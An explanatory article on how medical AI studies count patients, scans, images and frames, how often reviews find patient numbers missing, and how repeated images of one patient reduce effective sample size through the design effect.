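# How medical AI studies report patient and image numbers, and why data size and diversity are hard to compare

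## What medical AI studies count: patients, examinations, images and parts of images

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from clinical records to do part of a clinician's work, such as spotting a tumour on a scan. Most of it learns from images such as X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs, microscope slides and video from inside the gut. Developers give the software many examples with known answers, and it adjusts until its answers come close to them. More examples tend to make a better model and a more reliable test, so the number of examples is one of the first things readers look for in a study.

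Researchers do not agree on what counts as one example. It can be a person, a visit to the scanner, a picture or a small piece of a picture, and papers may call any of these a "sample" or a "case". Two studies can each report 10,000 samples when one has data from 10,000 people and the other has 100 pictures of each of 100 people. The patient count is the number of different people whose data a study uses, and the image count is the number of separate pictures, many of which may show the same person.

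A study can have far more images than patients. *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections* used 18,705 CT slices, the thin cross-sections that make up a scan, from 157 patients. *Fine-tuned large Language model for extracting newly identified acute brain infarcts* trained a language model to find new strokes in the text of brain-scan reports, and its training data had 5,573 reports from 5,573 patients. Going by the largest number in each paper, the spinal study is more than three times the size of the stroke study, but it has less than 3% as many patients.

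### The levels of counting

The largest unit is the institution, meaning the hospital or clinic that supplied the data. Next come the patient and then the examination, which is one visit or scan session. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, a study of software that looks for bleeding inside the skull, used 2,960 head CT scans taken at one hospital over two years. The researchers left out repeat scans of the same patient within six hours, but some patients came back later and appear more than once, so the study includes fewer than 2,960 patients. Each scan had about 180 slices, so the researchers could have reported over half a million images by counting each slice.

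Some studies count lesions or organs instead. *Predicting Surgical Difficulty in Rectal Cancer Surgery*, a review of AI models that read MRI scans before an operation, found 34 studies that described their training data in patients, with a median of 150. It could not include three others in its patient totals. One reported 28,080 images of individual lymph nodes. Another took 644 images from 129 patients and assigned each image separately to training or testing. The third reported 139 "patient sides", counting a patient's left and right as separate cases, and did not state the number of patients. The same lesion can also appear in more than one examination, as when a dermatologist photographs a mole at visits six months apart.

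Images and scans are particularly hard to count in CT, because software can build several 3D pictures, called reconstructions or volumes, from a single pass through the scanner. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2024) introduced CT-RATE, a chest CT collection of 21,304 patients, 25,692 scans, 50,188 volumes and more than 14.3 million slices. All four numbers are correct, and other researchers quote different ones. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lists CT-RATE at about 25,000. A review, *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), gives the training data of CT-CLIP, which Hamamci and colleagues built on CT-RATE, as 50,000 volumes in its text and 26,000 in a table.

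Which of two datasets is larger can depend on whether volumes or scans are counted. *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes* (2020) uses 36,316 chest CT volumes from the Duke University hospitals in the United States, keeping only the volume with the most slices from each scan. CT-RATE has nearly 14,000 more volumes than the Duke collection but over 10,000 fewer scans.

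Some studies count parts of images. A slice is one layer of a 3D scan, a frame is a still from a video, and a tile is a square of a whole-slide image, the digital scan of an entire pathology glass slide. Developers usually cut each whole-slide image into thousands of tiles. Video gives the most extreme numbers. *Kvasir-Capsule, a video capsule endoscopy dataset* (Smedsrud, Thambawita and colleagues, 2021) presents 117 recordings from small cameras that patients swallow, with 4,741,504 frames in total, or about 40,500 per recording. The paper's total of 4,741,621 "main data records" adds the 117 videos to the frames taken from them.

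The last items counted are augmented copies, which developers make by rotating, mirroring or changing the brightness of images they already have. Training on these copies as well as the originals often helps a model ignore accidental features of a picture, but the copies add no new patients or observations.

Studies also count labels and segmentation masks, which belong to none of these levels. A label is the answer that comes with an example, such as "pneumonia". A segmentation mask marks which pixels of an image belong to a structure, such as a polyp. A dataset can have fewer labels and masks than images. *HyperKvasir, a comprehensive multi-class image and video dataset for gastrointestinal endoscopy* (Borgli, Thambawita and colleagues, 2020) offers 110,079 images of the gut, of which 10,662 have a label and 1,000 have a mask. A dataset can also have far more labels than images. Hamamci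 and colleagues derived over 2.7 million question-and-answer pairs from CT-RATE, roughly 127 for every patient.

A study can avoid most of the confusion by reporting counts at every level, from patients to parts of images, and naming its unit of analysis, which is what it treats as one case when calculating results. For example, *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* reports 89 patients, 89 examinations, 304 slices, and 608 cropped images, each showing one breast. Its unit of analysis is the patient's examination, and the researchers state that they did not treat slices and crops as independent observations.

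### Training, validation and test data

Before training a model, developers divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data, a smaller set, to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test data until the end to estimate how the finished model performs on new cases. A headline total covers all three sets, so it can be large even when the test set is small.

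Medical researchers often say "validation" when they mean the final test. The *CT-RATE* download page lists 20,000 patients for training and 1,304 for validation, and Hamamci and colleagues report their in-house results on those 1,304.

External validation is more clearly defined, as a test on data from a source that played no part in building the model. Hamamci and colleagues tested their model, CT-CLIP, this way twice. They used public scans from the Duke collection, then invited an outside team to run the released model on that team's private scans. They compared CT-CLIP with an older design they had trained on the same data, using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CT-CLIP scored 0.102 higher on the in-house data, and 0.085 and 0.087 higher on the two outside sets.

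Generalisability is how well a model's performance holds for people, sites and equipment outside its own data. Diversity is how much a dataset varies in its people, sites, equipment, diseases and time. A dataset can be diverse in some respects but not others. For example, CT-RATE covers patients aged 18 to 102 and scanners from several manufacturers, but all its scans come from a single centre.

### Three datasets at more than one level

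*A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* (Ricci Lara, Rodríguez Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,616 images of 1,246 lesions in 623 patients at a hospital in Buenos Aires, an average of two lesions and 2.6 images per patient. One patient has 63 lesions, about a twentieth of the total. Each lesion has up to five dermoscopy images, taken through a magnifying instrument held to the skin, and up to two ordinary photographs.

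Doctors photographed some lesions more often than others, so the make-up of this dataset depends on the unit counted. Ordinary moles are 45% of the lesions but 37% of the images, because a mole has 1.1 images on average and a melanoma has 1.5. A biopsy confirmed the diagnosis for 58% of the lesions and 64% of the images. Skin tone is recorded for 91% of the patients and, by Ricci Lara and colleagues' count, more than 93% of the images. Anyone comparing the share of moles in this dataset with the share in another needs to know whether each is a share of lesions or of images.

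The second dataset, *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019), is a collection of chest X-rays from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, with 67,625 patients, 109,931 reports and 160,868 images. (The methods section gives 168,861 images, apparently by mistake, since the exclusions in the paper's own table lead to 160,868.) Each examination has one report but often includes both a front and a side view, so there are about 1.5 times as many images as reports. Patients have 2.37 images on average and 119 at most. The largest number of examinations for one patient is 116, and since that patient can have at most 119 images, nearly all of those examinations produced a single image. The labels total 177,628 findings and 249,469 anatomical locations.

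An average of 2.37 images per patient can describe a dataset in which everyone has two or three images, or one in which most people have a single image and a few have dozens. The distribution is therefore worth reporting, and some studies do so. In the external test set of *Development and External Validation of an Efficient Deep Learning Model*, an ultrasound study of a parasitic liver disease, 47% of the patients have exactly one image, while seven have more than 20. How much each additional image of the same person adds statistically depends on how alike the images are.

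In *Multi modal fusion of medical imaging and biomechanical data*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) count smaller units than the skin and chest collections do. They scanned 120 athletes once each and combined the CT images with measurements of movement to predict who was injured. Each scan gave 60 to 80 usable slices, about 8,000 in all. They then augmented the data by rotation, flipping, added noise and changes in brightness, which multiplied it by 2.5, and they report training the network on "more than 20,000 slice-level samples".

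That total overstates even the number of training slices. The 8,000 original slices come from all 120 athletes, of whom the researchers assigned 84 to training, 18 to validation and 18 to testing. At the average number of slices per athlete, the 84 training athletes supply about 5,600 slices, or 14,000 after augmentation. A doctor judged each athlete as injured or not injured, so the study has only 120 labels, 84 of them for training, and all of an athlete's slices share one label.

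Li and colleagues kept each athlete's data in a single part of the split, which is sound practice. But the held-out test set has only 18 people, so one more or one fewer correctly classified athlete changes the accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. They also repeated the evaluation with cross-validation, holding out each tenth of the athletes in turn. This makes fuller use of the 120 athletes, but the sample is still 120, not 20,000.

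### Why the image count is the easy one

A computer can easily count image files, but to count patients it needs an identifier, in each file or in a separate table, that links the images of one person. Hospitals have such an identifier, the medical record number, and the Duke researchers used it to make sure that no patient appeared in more than one part of their data. But a record number is also personal information. Before hospitals share images, they de-identify them by removing anything that could reveal who the patient is, which can also remove the link between a patient's images.

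Borgli and colleagues report no number of patients for the HyperKvasir dataset, and people who download the files have no practical way to work one out. Before the images left the Norwegian hospital that collected them, staff removed all metadata and gave every file a random name. Because this made the data fully anonymous, the Norwegian privacy authority waived the need for patients' consent, and the team could publish everything openly.

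De-identified data can still show how many patients a dataset includes. In CT-RATE, the file name "valid_53_a_1" means the first reconstruction of scan "a" of patient 53 in the validation set, so anyone can count the patients without learning who they are. Ricci Lara and colleagues gave each patient an arbitrary code, rounded ages to five-year steps and discarded or cropped photographs that showed faces or tattoos. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a guide for clinical researchers, recommends de-identifying data before sharing it and keeping the study identifiers that link images to clinical data and outcomes.

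Other collections record only part of the link between images and patients. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) warn in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* that the 10,015 images show fewer than 10,015 lesions, since some lesions appear at several magnifications or angles. *Multimodal skin lesion classification for early cancer diagnosis using deep learning* describes a column of lesion identifiers in the dataset that lets users group the images of one lesion. The identifiers don't group the images of one person, and most patients in the Vienna follow-up programme that supplied part of the collection have several moles. Kvasir-Capsule links frames by video. Smedsrud and colleagues kept all frames of a video in the same part of their data split, as did the researchers who reused the data for *ADD-Net*. This prevents frames from one examination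 from appearing in more than one part, but a patient who swallowed a capsule twice could still do so.

Pictures from websites and teaching atlases may never have been linked to individual patients. Borgli and colleagues list several such atlases alongside the research datasets in their field, in a table that gives the size of every collection in images or videos but never in patients. Surveys then compare datasets by the figure that is easiest to find. *Project Imaging-X* (2026), for example, covers more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets and tracks their growth by number of images. Duplicates can inflate even this figure. Kirchhoff and colleagues found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates among 565,000 3D images from public sources.

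Studies that reuse public files lack any information missing from those files. *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding*, a review of AI that interprets video of operations, found that 16.0% of studies gave no patient count. It found details such as patients' age or sex mostly in studies whose researchers had collected the data themselves.

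## How often patient numbers are missing

Four reviews of medical AI datasets or studies give enough detail to calculate how often patient counts are missing. The rates range from 16% to 84%, and much of that gap comes from differences in what the reviewers examined and what they counted as reporting a patient number. Many other reviews did not check for patient counts.

### Open datasets of eye images

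Khan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, searched the medical literature and Google for eye-image datasets open to anyone. They found 140 and obtained 94, and their main results cover only those 94. Of the rest, 27 had dead links or owners who never replied, and 19 required a licence, an official approval or a payment. The reviewers counted an item as reported if it appeared anywhere in a dataset's documentation or in the paper describing it, even as a single total.

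All 94 datasets had an image count, although the reviewers had to estimate the count for one collection of iris photographs from its description. Another count, the number of patients, was missing for 39 datasets (41%), and the reviewers had no comparable way to estimate it. The file format was available for every dataset and the camera or scanner for 85%, but 74% had no information on age, sex or ethnicity, even in summary.

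Of the 94 datasets, 55 give a patient count, with a median of 50 patients. The median number of images, 220, covers all 94 datasets, so the two medians describe different groups. Datasets without a patient count are 41% of the datasets but hold 22% of the images. Some of them are large and well known. EyePACS, a collection of 88,702 photographs for detecting diabetic eye damage, is among the three largest datasets in the review and holds 78% of the images in datasets without a patient count.

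### The false average of images per patient

The abstract of the eye review gives totals of 507,724 images and 122,364 patients. Dividing these totals gives the wrong number of images per patient for open eye datasets (about 4.1), because the image total includes the 39 datasets with no patient count and the patient total does not. Khan and colleagues write "at least" before the number of patients in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract.

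The review's table lists each dataset separately, so a reader can redo the division using only the datasets that report both patients and images. These 55 datasets hold 394,143 images, or 3.2 per patient. Even this average is misleading, because one set of photographs from Niger and Ethiopia showing trachoma, an infection of the eye, is listed with 85,550 patients but only 1,656 images. If each photograph shows one person, the set can include at most 1,656 people, and the larger number may describe a wider group from which the photographs came. This entry accounts for 70% of all the patients in the review, and without it the average rises to 10.7 images per patient.

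Three more datasets list more patients than images: DRIVE (400 patients and 40 images), the Hamilton Eye Institute's set (910 and 169) and a glaucoma collection from Singapore (3,280 and 650). An error can also be in the opposite direction. MRL Eye, a set of pictures of healthy eyes, has 84,898 images of only 37 people, or about 2,300 each. The average depends heavily on which of these entries are included.

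| Datasets included | Images | Patients | Images per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 94, as in the published totals | 507,724 | 122,364 | 4.1 |
| The 55 with a patient count | 394,143 | 122,364 | 3.2 |
| The 55 without the trachoma set | 392,487 | 36,814 | 10.7 |
| The 55 without the four sets that list more patients than images | 391,628 | 32,224 | 12.2 |
| The same, also without MRL Eye | 306,730 | 32,187 | 9.5 |

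The median dataset has two images per patient, which is what one photograph of each eye would produce, so none of these averages describes a typical dataset. The four odd entries also show that a reported patient count can differ from the number of people in the pictures. All four would pass an audit that only checks whether a number is reported.

### Copies and later lists

*A Global Review of Publicly Available Datasets Containing Fundus Images* (Krzywicki, Brona and colleagues, 2023) updated the older review's list of datasets of fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. Of the 54 datasets on that list, 47 were still available. The reviewers added 73 more from Google and from Kaggle, a website where users share data. Their table gives the number of photographs for all 120 datasets but doesn't give the number of patients for 101 of them (84%).

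Khan and colleagues had already listed the datasets behind 18 of those 19 patient counts. The other count, 5,000, seems to come from another version of a Chinese dataset on their list. So the 73 additions included at most one new patient count.

The 84% is a share of online listings, some of which appear to be copies of each other. Six listings have 3,662 photographs each, and several of these have names that refer to resizing, filtering or conversion to grey. Two others have 2,608 photographs each and the same file size. Users seem to have downloaded a dataset, processed the pictures and posted the result under a new name without any patient information, so there must be fewer than 101 independent collections without a patient count. Still, 84% is a fair estimate of the chance that a developer who searches for fundus photographs and uses whatever is available will find no patient count.

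Datasets also disappear. Krzywicki and colleagues could reach only 74 of the 94 datasets that the earlier reviewers had downloaded, mostly because the websites had gone offline. If a patient count appears only on a dataset's website, it is lost when the site goes offline, though copies of the images may stay in circulation.

Datasets of malaria microscope images also often omit patient numbers. In *An interactive mindmap of blood film images for automated malaria diagnosis*, Isewon, Adegoke and colleagues (2025) collected 71 datasets of blood smears from studies published between 2014 and 2024. Most of the images are fields of view, each showing a small area of a smear, so one patient can supply many. One dataset has 566 images from seven patients and another has 8,145 from 36. Among the first 27 datasets in their table, 15 give no number of patients and two give no number of images. Four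 of the 11 that anyone can download lack a patient count, compared with 11 of the other 16. These numbers are small, but they suggest that making data public does not in itself cause the omission. Researchers who publish a dataset may describe it more carefully.

### Studies of surgical video

Reviews of studies measure something slightly different from reviews of datasets, because dozens of papers may use the same dataset and each may or may not repeat its number of patients. The largest of the four reviews, *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding*, covers 188 studies of video from keyhole operations in the abdomen, published between 2010 and March 2025. Thirty of them gave no information on patient counts, which is the 16.0% already mentioned. Twenty-five studies (13.3%) did not clearly state the size of their data in any unit.

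The reviewers do not state how many studies fall into both groups, so the share of studies that lack at least one of the two numbers is between 16% (if all 25 are among the 30) and 29% (if the groups do not overlap).

The median number of frames was 3,600, and the largest study had 901,000. The median number of patients was 40, and the median number of videos, among studies that reported it, was 65. Each median comes from a different subset of the 188 studies, so dividing them to get 1.6 videos or 90 frames per patient may not describe a typical patient.

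Some percentages in the paper are not based on all 188 studies. The reviewers report that 14 studies, or 17.3%, described patients by characteristics such as age or sex, but 14 is 17.3% of about 81 studies and 7.4% of 188. There is a smaller error in the share of studies that kept each patient's data on one side of the split. The paper gives it as 58.5% with a count of 109, but 109 out of 188 is 58.0%. The count is probably correct, since it adds up to 188 with the other two groups in the same passage. The two rates that matter here, 30 and 25 out of 188, are correct as printed.

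The 16% may be relatively low partly because many of these studies use the same data. Of the 121 that used public data, 68 used Cholec80, a set of videos of gallbladder removal, or a dataset derived from it. Researchers who use a well-known public dataset can copy the number of patients from its description. However, the patient counts of different studies can't be added up, because the total would include the Cholec80 patients dozens of times.

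The reviewers also found that papers in medical journals described the origin and selection of their data more completely than papers in technical or mixed journals. They did not compare patient counts separately, but the same difference may apply, since clinical papers tend to give selection criteria and patient numbers in the same paragraph.

### Radiology before 2020

An earlier and broader review by Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, gives typical study sizes but not how often patient counts are missing. It covered 535 papers published from 2015 to 2019 that applied deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current image software, to X-rays, CT, MRI and other scans. The median study had 460 patients, with a range of three to 313,318. The median number of images was 1,993 "where reported", so some studies did not report an image count.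 The reviewers add no such note to the patient numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether all 535 papers reported them.

They add that there were on average just over four images per patient. This figure appears to be the median number of images, 1,993, divided by the median number of patients, 460, which gives 4.3. That is not an average of images per patient. Suppose three studies have 10, 100 and 1,000 patients, and 5,000, 100 and 1,000 images respectively. The medians are 100 patients and 1,000 images, and dividing them gives ten images per patient, but the actual ratios are 500, one and one.

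Differences in counting probably affect the figure as well. Two thirds of the studies used MRI or CT. If every study had counted slices, 460 patients would normally supply far more than 2,000 images. Some studies must have counted a whole scan as one image, so the reviewers' median mixes scan counts with slice counts.

### Studies of written reports

One patient can have many reports, so studies of models that learn from text need to give a patient count, just as studies of models that learn from images do. *A scoping review of natural language processing of radiology reports* (Saha, Burns and Kulkarni, 2023) examined 44 studies of software that extracts information from the written reports of breast scans. The number of breast cancer patients was unclear in 28 studies (64%), while the number of reports was unclear in only eight (18%).

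The review's text gives a different fraction, 24 out of 39, because it covers only the studies that built a new system. The other five studies tested an existing system, and by subtraction, four of them also left the number of patients unclear. Either way, the number of patients was unclear in more than 60% of studies.

Large collections seem to be the worst documented. Eight studies used more than 100,000 reports, but only two studies in total gave a patient count above 10,000. So at least six of the eight either had more than ten reports per patient or did not give a clear number of patients, and the second is more likely for most of them.

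The 64% may include some studies that reported their total number of patients but not how many had breast cancer, since 15 of the 44 studies also covered other diseases. The reviewers assumed that a patient could have several reports unless a study stated otherwise, so they did not treat the number of reports as the number of patients.

*A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Applied to Radiology Reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) covers 164 papers on reports of all kinds of scan, published between 2015 and October 2019. In 135 of them (82%), the researchers gave the size of their data as a number of radiology reports. The others used sentences, patients or a mixture of sources, or gave no exact size. Casey and colleagues recorded one "dataset size" for each paper, so their review cannot show how many of the 135 also stated the number of patients. They also found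 that 93 of the 164 papers left unclear how the researchers had chosen their sample, for example whether they took every patient in a given period.

### What newer audits look for

Many recent audits focus on who the patients are and treat missing patient counts as a side issue. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) examines contests in which teams train models on the same data. The organisers reported the sex distribution in 30% of the contest tasks and a sufficiently detailed age distribution in 5%, and in 19% they adequately described how they had split the data. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* lists the number of images in each of 54 datasets and whether the dataset reports age, sex, ethnicity and skin type.

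An audit needs patient numbers to calculate what share of patients are children, though it can check whether datasets report age without them. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* covers 180 public datasets, but only 117 had enough information on age. Children made up 4,558 of the 489,743 patients in those 117 datasets, or under 1%. The share in the other 63 is unknown.

Reviewers who pool the accuracy of AI systems also encounter missing counts. *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence* includes six studies with no participant count. *Artificial intelligence for pathologic myopia classification based on the META-PM system* gives the size of its studies as an "input number", meaning the number of images. A dental review, *Predicting alveolar nerve injury and the difficulty level of extraction*, reports 12,419 images and 11,190 teeth, but the images come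 from six studies and the teeth from only the four that reported how many they had assessed.

A case count can also include the same people more than once. *State of abdominal CT datasets* audits 45 public datasets, totalling 47,049 CT studies, and records which cases came from older datasets. All 90 cases in one dataset, DenseVNet, came from earlier collections, as did 10% of the cases in another, LiTS. Adding up the sizes of overlapping datasets counts some patients twice, even when every dataset reports its size correctly.

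Brain-imaging archives, which often hold repeated scans of the same volunteers taken over years, show that large collections can report the numbers of both people and scans. *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) lists both for each dataset in its collection, along with the number of people who have at least three scans. ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, has 23,037 scans of 3,120 people, or 7.4 per person. BSNIP1, another dataset, has 1,323 scans of 1,089 people, or 1.2 per person. ADNI has 17 times as many scans as BSNIP1 but about three times as many people.

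These are counts of recorded identities. In the same paper, two of the source datasets, WRAP and WRAPnew, used the same subject identifiers, so the researchers merged them before counting. Without that step, adding up the datasets would have double-counted people who appear in both.

Individual studies can report this much too. *RadPRISM* (2026), which trains a model on X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them, gives the number of samples, examinations and patients for each part of its data. The training set has 258,236 samples from 162,650 examinations of 91,659 patients, and the test set has 32,560 samples from 20,476 examinations of 11,457 patients. Both sets therefore have about 2.8 samples per patient. Examples like this don't show how common such complete reporting is.

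### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The four reviews with a usable rate differ in what they examined and in what the reviewers accepted as reported.

| Review | What it examined | No patient count | No count of images, frames or reports | What passed as a patient count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 94 eye-image datasets | 39 (41%) | 0 | Any number in the documentation or paper |
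| Krzywicki and colleagues | 120 online listings of fundus photographs | 101 (84%) | 0 | No rule stated |
| Saha and colleagues | 44 studies of breast-scan reports | 28 (64%) | 8 (18%) | A clear number of breast cancer patients |
| *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* | 188 studies of surgical video | 30 (16%) | 25 (13%), no clear size in any unit | Any information on the number of patients |

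The simple average of the four rates is 51%, and pooling all 446 datasets and studies gives 44%. Neither figure describes medical AI as a whole, because the result depends on how many datasets or studies each group of reviewers happened to collect, and the two eye reviews share 47 datasets.

Mixing datasets with studies also causes a problem, because the same item can be missing at very different rates in each. In the audit of children's data, researchers checked 46 recent conference papers and the 62 public datasets that those papers cited. Patients' ages were missing from 85% of the papers but only 35% of the datasets. Patient counts could show a similar gap, or the opposite one where every study uses the same well-documented dataset.

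The rates also depend on how strict the reviewers' rules were. The breast-report reviewers wanted a clear number for one disease, while the surgical reviewers counted patient numbers as missing only if a study gave no information on patients. If each group had used the other's rule, their rates would probably have been closer together. The surgical reviewers were stricter about data size, for which they required a "clear statement", so that review's two figures are not fully comparable either.

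These reviews do not show whether reporting is improving. The rate of missing patient numbers rose from 41% to 84% between the two eye reviews, but the later one added dozens of Kaggle listings, some of them apparent copies, so the rise may not mean that reporting got worse. The breast-report review pools papers from 1997 to 2022. In the surgical review, 170 of the 188 studies date from 2020 or later, so its 16% rate mostly reflects recent work, and there are too few older studies for a comparison. Measuring a trend would require applying one definition to studies from the same field in successive years, and none of the four reviews presents its patient-count rate that way.

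## How much information a further image of the same patient adds

A model's score on a test set is an estimate, because another sample of patients would give a slightly different score. Researchers often report it with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the interval typically narrows with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

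That rule assumes independent cases, where the result on one case doesn't help predict the result on another. Images of one patient are not independent. They share anatomy, scan geometry and the disease itself, according to *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (Antonijevic and Vidakovic, 2026). If a model mistakes a healed rib fracture for a tumour, it will probably raise a false alarm on every X-ray of that person. Ten X-rays would then produce ten errors, but they would be evidence about only one person.

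### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the results on one patient's images are. *A comparative study of R functions for clustered data analysis* explains it through variation between groups and within them. Here the groups are patients, and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between patients. If ρ is 0, results on two images of the same patient are no more alike than results on images of two different patients, and if ρ is 1, the model is either right on all of a patient's images or wrong on all of them.

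*Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*, a guide to electrical measurements of the retina, explains that measuring both eyes is as good as doubling the number of people if the two eyes' results are uncorrelated, and adds nothing if they are perfectly correlated.

To find what happens in between, suppose each patient has m images and the result on a single image has variance σ². If the images were independent, the average over one patient's images would have variance σ²/m. Correlation adds a term for every pair of images, and the variance becomes:

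σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the total number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent images that would give the same precision.

Suppose a model is tested on 20 images from each of 500 patients, and every image shows the disease. The model detects it in 90% of the 10,000 images, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it finds, is 90%. At ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 10,000 images have the precision of about 950 independent ones. The margin of error is about ±1.9 percentage points, compared with ±0.6 if the images were treated as independent.

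| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin on a sensitivity of 90% | Most the 500 patients can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.6 points | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 3,448 | ±1.0 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 952 | ±1.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 552 | ±2.5 | 556 |
| 1 | 20 | 500 | ±2.6 | 500 |

The last column gives the limit of the effective sample size as the number of images per patient grows, which is the number of patients divided by ρ. For 500 patients and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 500/0.5 = 1,000. One image per patient gives an effective sample size of 500, a second raises it to 667, and 20 images per patient reach 95% of the limit. A 21st image of every patient would add 500 images but raise the effective sample size by only about two, while one image from each of 500 new patients could raise it by 500.

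At ρ = 0.5, a test needs at least 5,000 patients to reach the ±0.6 that 10,000 independent images would give, however many images each patient has.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a similar example using EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity that researchers cut into short segments called epochs. With 600 epochs from 30 people and ρ = 0.6, the effective sample size is about 48. Because ρ is rarely known precisely and can vary from person to person, they advise using the number of people as the main measure of sample size when a model is meant for new patients. This is cautious because it amounts to assuming ρ = 1.

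### Unequal numbers of images

The formula assumes that every patient has the same number of images. When the numbers differ, m should be calculated by counting, for each image, how many images its patient has, and then averaging those counts over all images. This gives more weight to patients with many images than the average number of images per patient does.

Suppose the 500 patients still have 10,000 images between them, but 400 have five each and 100 have 80 each. The average is still 20 images per patient, but a randomly picked image comes from a patient with 65 images on average. At ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 33 and the effective sample size is 303, which is lower than the number of patients. The margin is ±3.4 points. The overall sensitivity mostly reflects the 100 patients who supply 80% of the images.

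An analyst can recover most of the loss by calculating sensitivity for each patient and averaging the results, which gives each patient equal weight. With the same images, the effective sample size then rises to about 860 and the margin falls to ±2.0.

Large public test sets also differ in how many images they have per patient. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested models on several chest X-ray collections in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. Their NIH ChestX-ray14 test set has 25,596 images of 2,797 patients, and their PadChest test set has 22,045 images of 13,438 patients. At ρ = 0.5, with images spread evenly across patients, the effective sample size would be about 5,000 for the NIH set and about 16,700 for PadChest, even though the NIH set has more images.

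### What ρ is in practice

For a test of accuracy, the relevant ρ is the correlation between images of the same patient in whether the model is right. Papers more often report the intraclass correlation of some other quantity, which can differ a lot from this ρ.

*Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) presents NEO, a model that predicts whether drug treatment before surgery will clear a breast tumour. The researchers ran NEO separately on each slide from 247 patients who had more than one slide, typically four. The intraclass correlation of the scores was 0.934, so four slides from one patient give about as much information as 1.05 independent slides.

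That figure is probably too high to use in calculating the margin of error on NEO's accuracy. NEO also uses clinical information, which is identical for all of a patient's slides and so makes their scores more alike. A version using only the images needed an average of 1.4 slides to reach a stability threshold that the full model met with one, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.8. Scores differ between patients partly because some respond to treatment and others do not, but sensitivity is measured only in patients who respond, whose scores are likely to differ less from one another.

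Results on the two eyes of the same infant give a more direct value for ρ. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, use a study in which trained readers, not software, checked photographs of premature babies' eyes for a retinal disease. Among 71 babies with no serious disease in either eye, the readers raised a false alarm on both eyes in three babies and on one eye in seven. If errors on the two eyes were unrelated, about 12 babies would have had a false alarm on one eye only. The difference between seven and 12 corresponds to ρ of about 0.4. The same calculation for missed disease, in 20 babies with both eyes affected, gives about 0.3. Both samples are small, and two photographs of the same eye would probably be more alike than photographs of two eyes.

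The chest X-ray study gives an indirect estimate for AI models. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated how large a difference in performance between patient groups, such as men and women, would arise by chance, first treating every image as independent and then keeping each patient's images together. Across 117 models, keeping them together typically made the chance difference 1.18 times as large for AUROC, 1.44 times for sensitivity and 2.10 times for the false positive rate, the share of images without a finding that the model flags as having one. Squaring these ratios gives approximate design effects of 1.4, 2.1 and 4.4.

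None of the groups averages more than about 4.2 images per patient, so the design effect could not reach 4.4 if every patient had the same number of images, even at ρ = 1. Patients with many X-rays probably raised it. Repeated images may affect the false positive rate most, because most images lack any given finding and each patient therefore contributes more images to this rate than to sensitivity.

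Researchers cannot apply a design effect from one study directly to another, because it depends on the number of images per patient. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* therefore reports intraclass correlations for 39 characteristics, which readers planning a trial could use to calculate design effects for their own group sizes.

When neither ρ nor the number of patients is known, an analyst can test a range of values for both. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* used 1,813 hospital episodes with no patient identifier. It assumed between one and three episodes per patient and values of ρ from 0 to 0.5, then recorded the lowest ρ at which each of its 66 results would stop being statistically significant. Readers can do the same with images. If a paper reports a sensitivity of 90% on 10,000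 images and no patient count, the margin at ρ = 0.5 is ±1.0 points with five images per patient and ±3.0 points with 50.

### Calculating an honest margin

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examines 221 image segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a conference on medical image computing. More than half did not assess how much performance varied, and only one reported confidence intervals. Researchers can adjust confidence intervals for repeated images in several ways, all of which require knowing which images belong to which patient.

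The simplest way to handle several images of the same patient is to reduce them to a single result and then use the ordinary formulas, with patients as the cases. The analyst can pick one image, average the scores or take the highest score.

Picking one image discards information. When Ying and colleagues used only left eyes, the confidence interval for sensitivity was 35 percentage points wide, compared with 23 to 24 when they used both eyes and allowed for the correlation between them. According to the guide to retinal measurements, averaging the two eyes hides variation that a clinic measuring one eye would encounter, because the average varies less than a single measurement.

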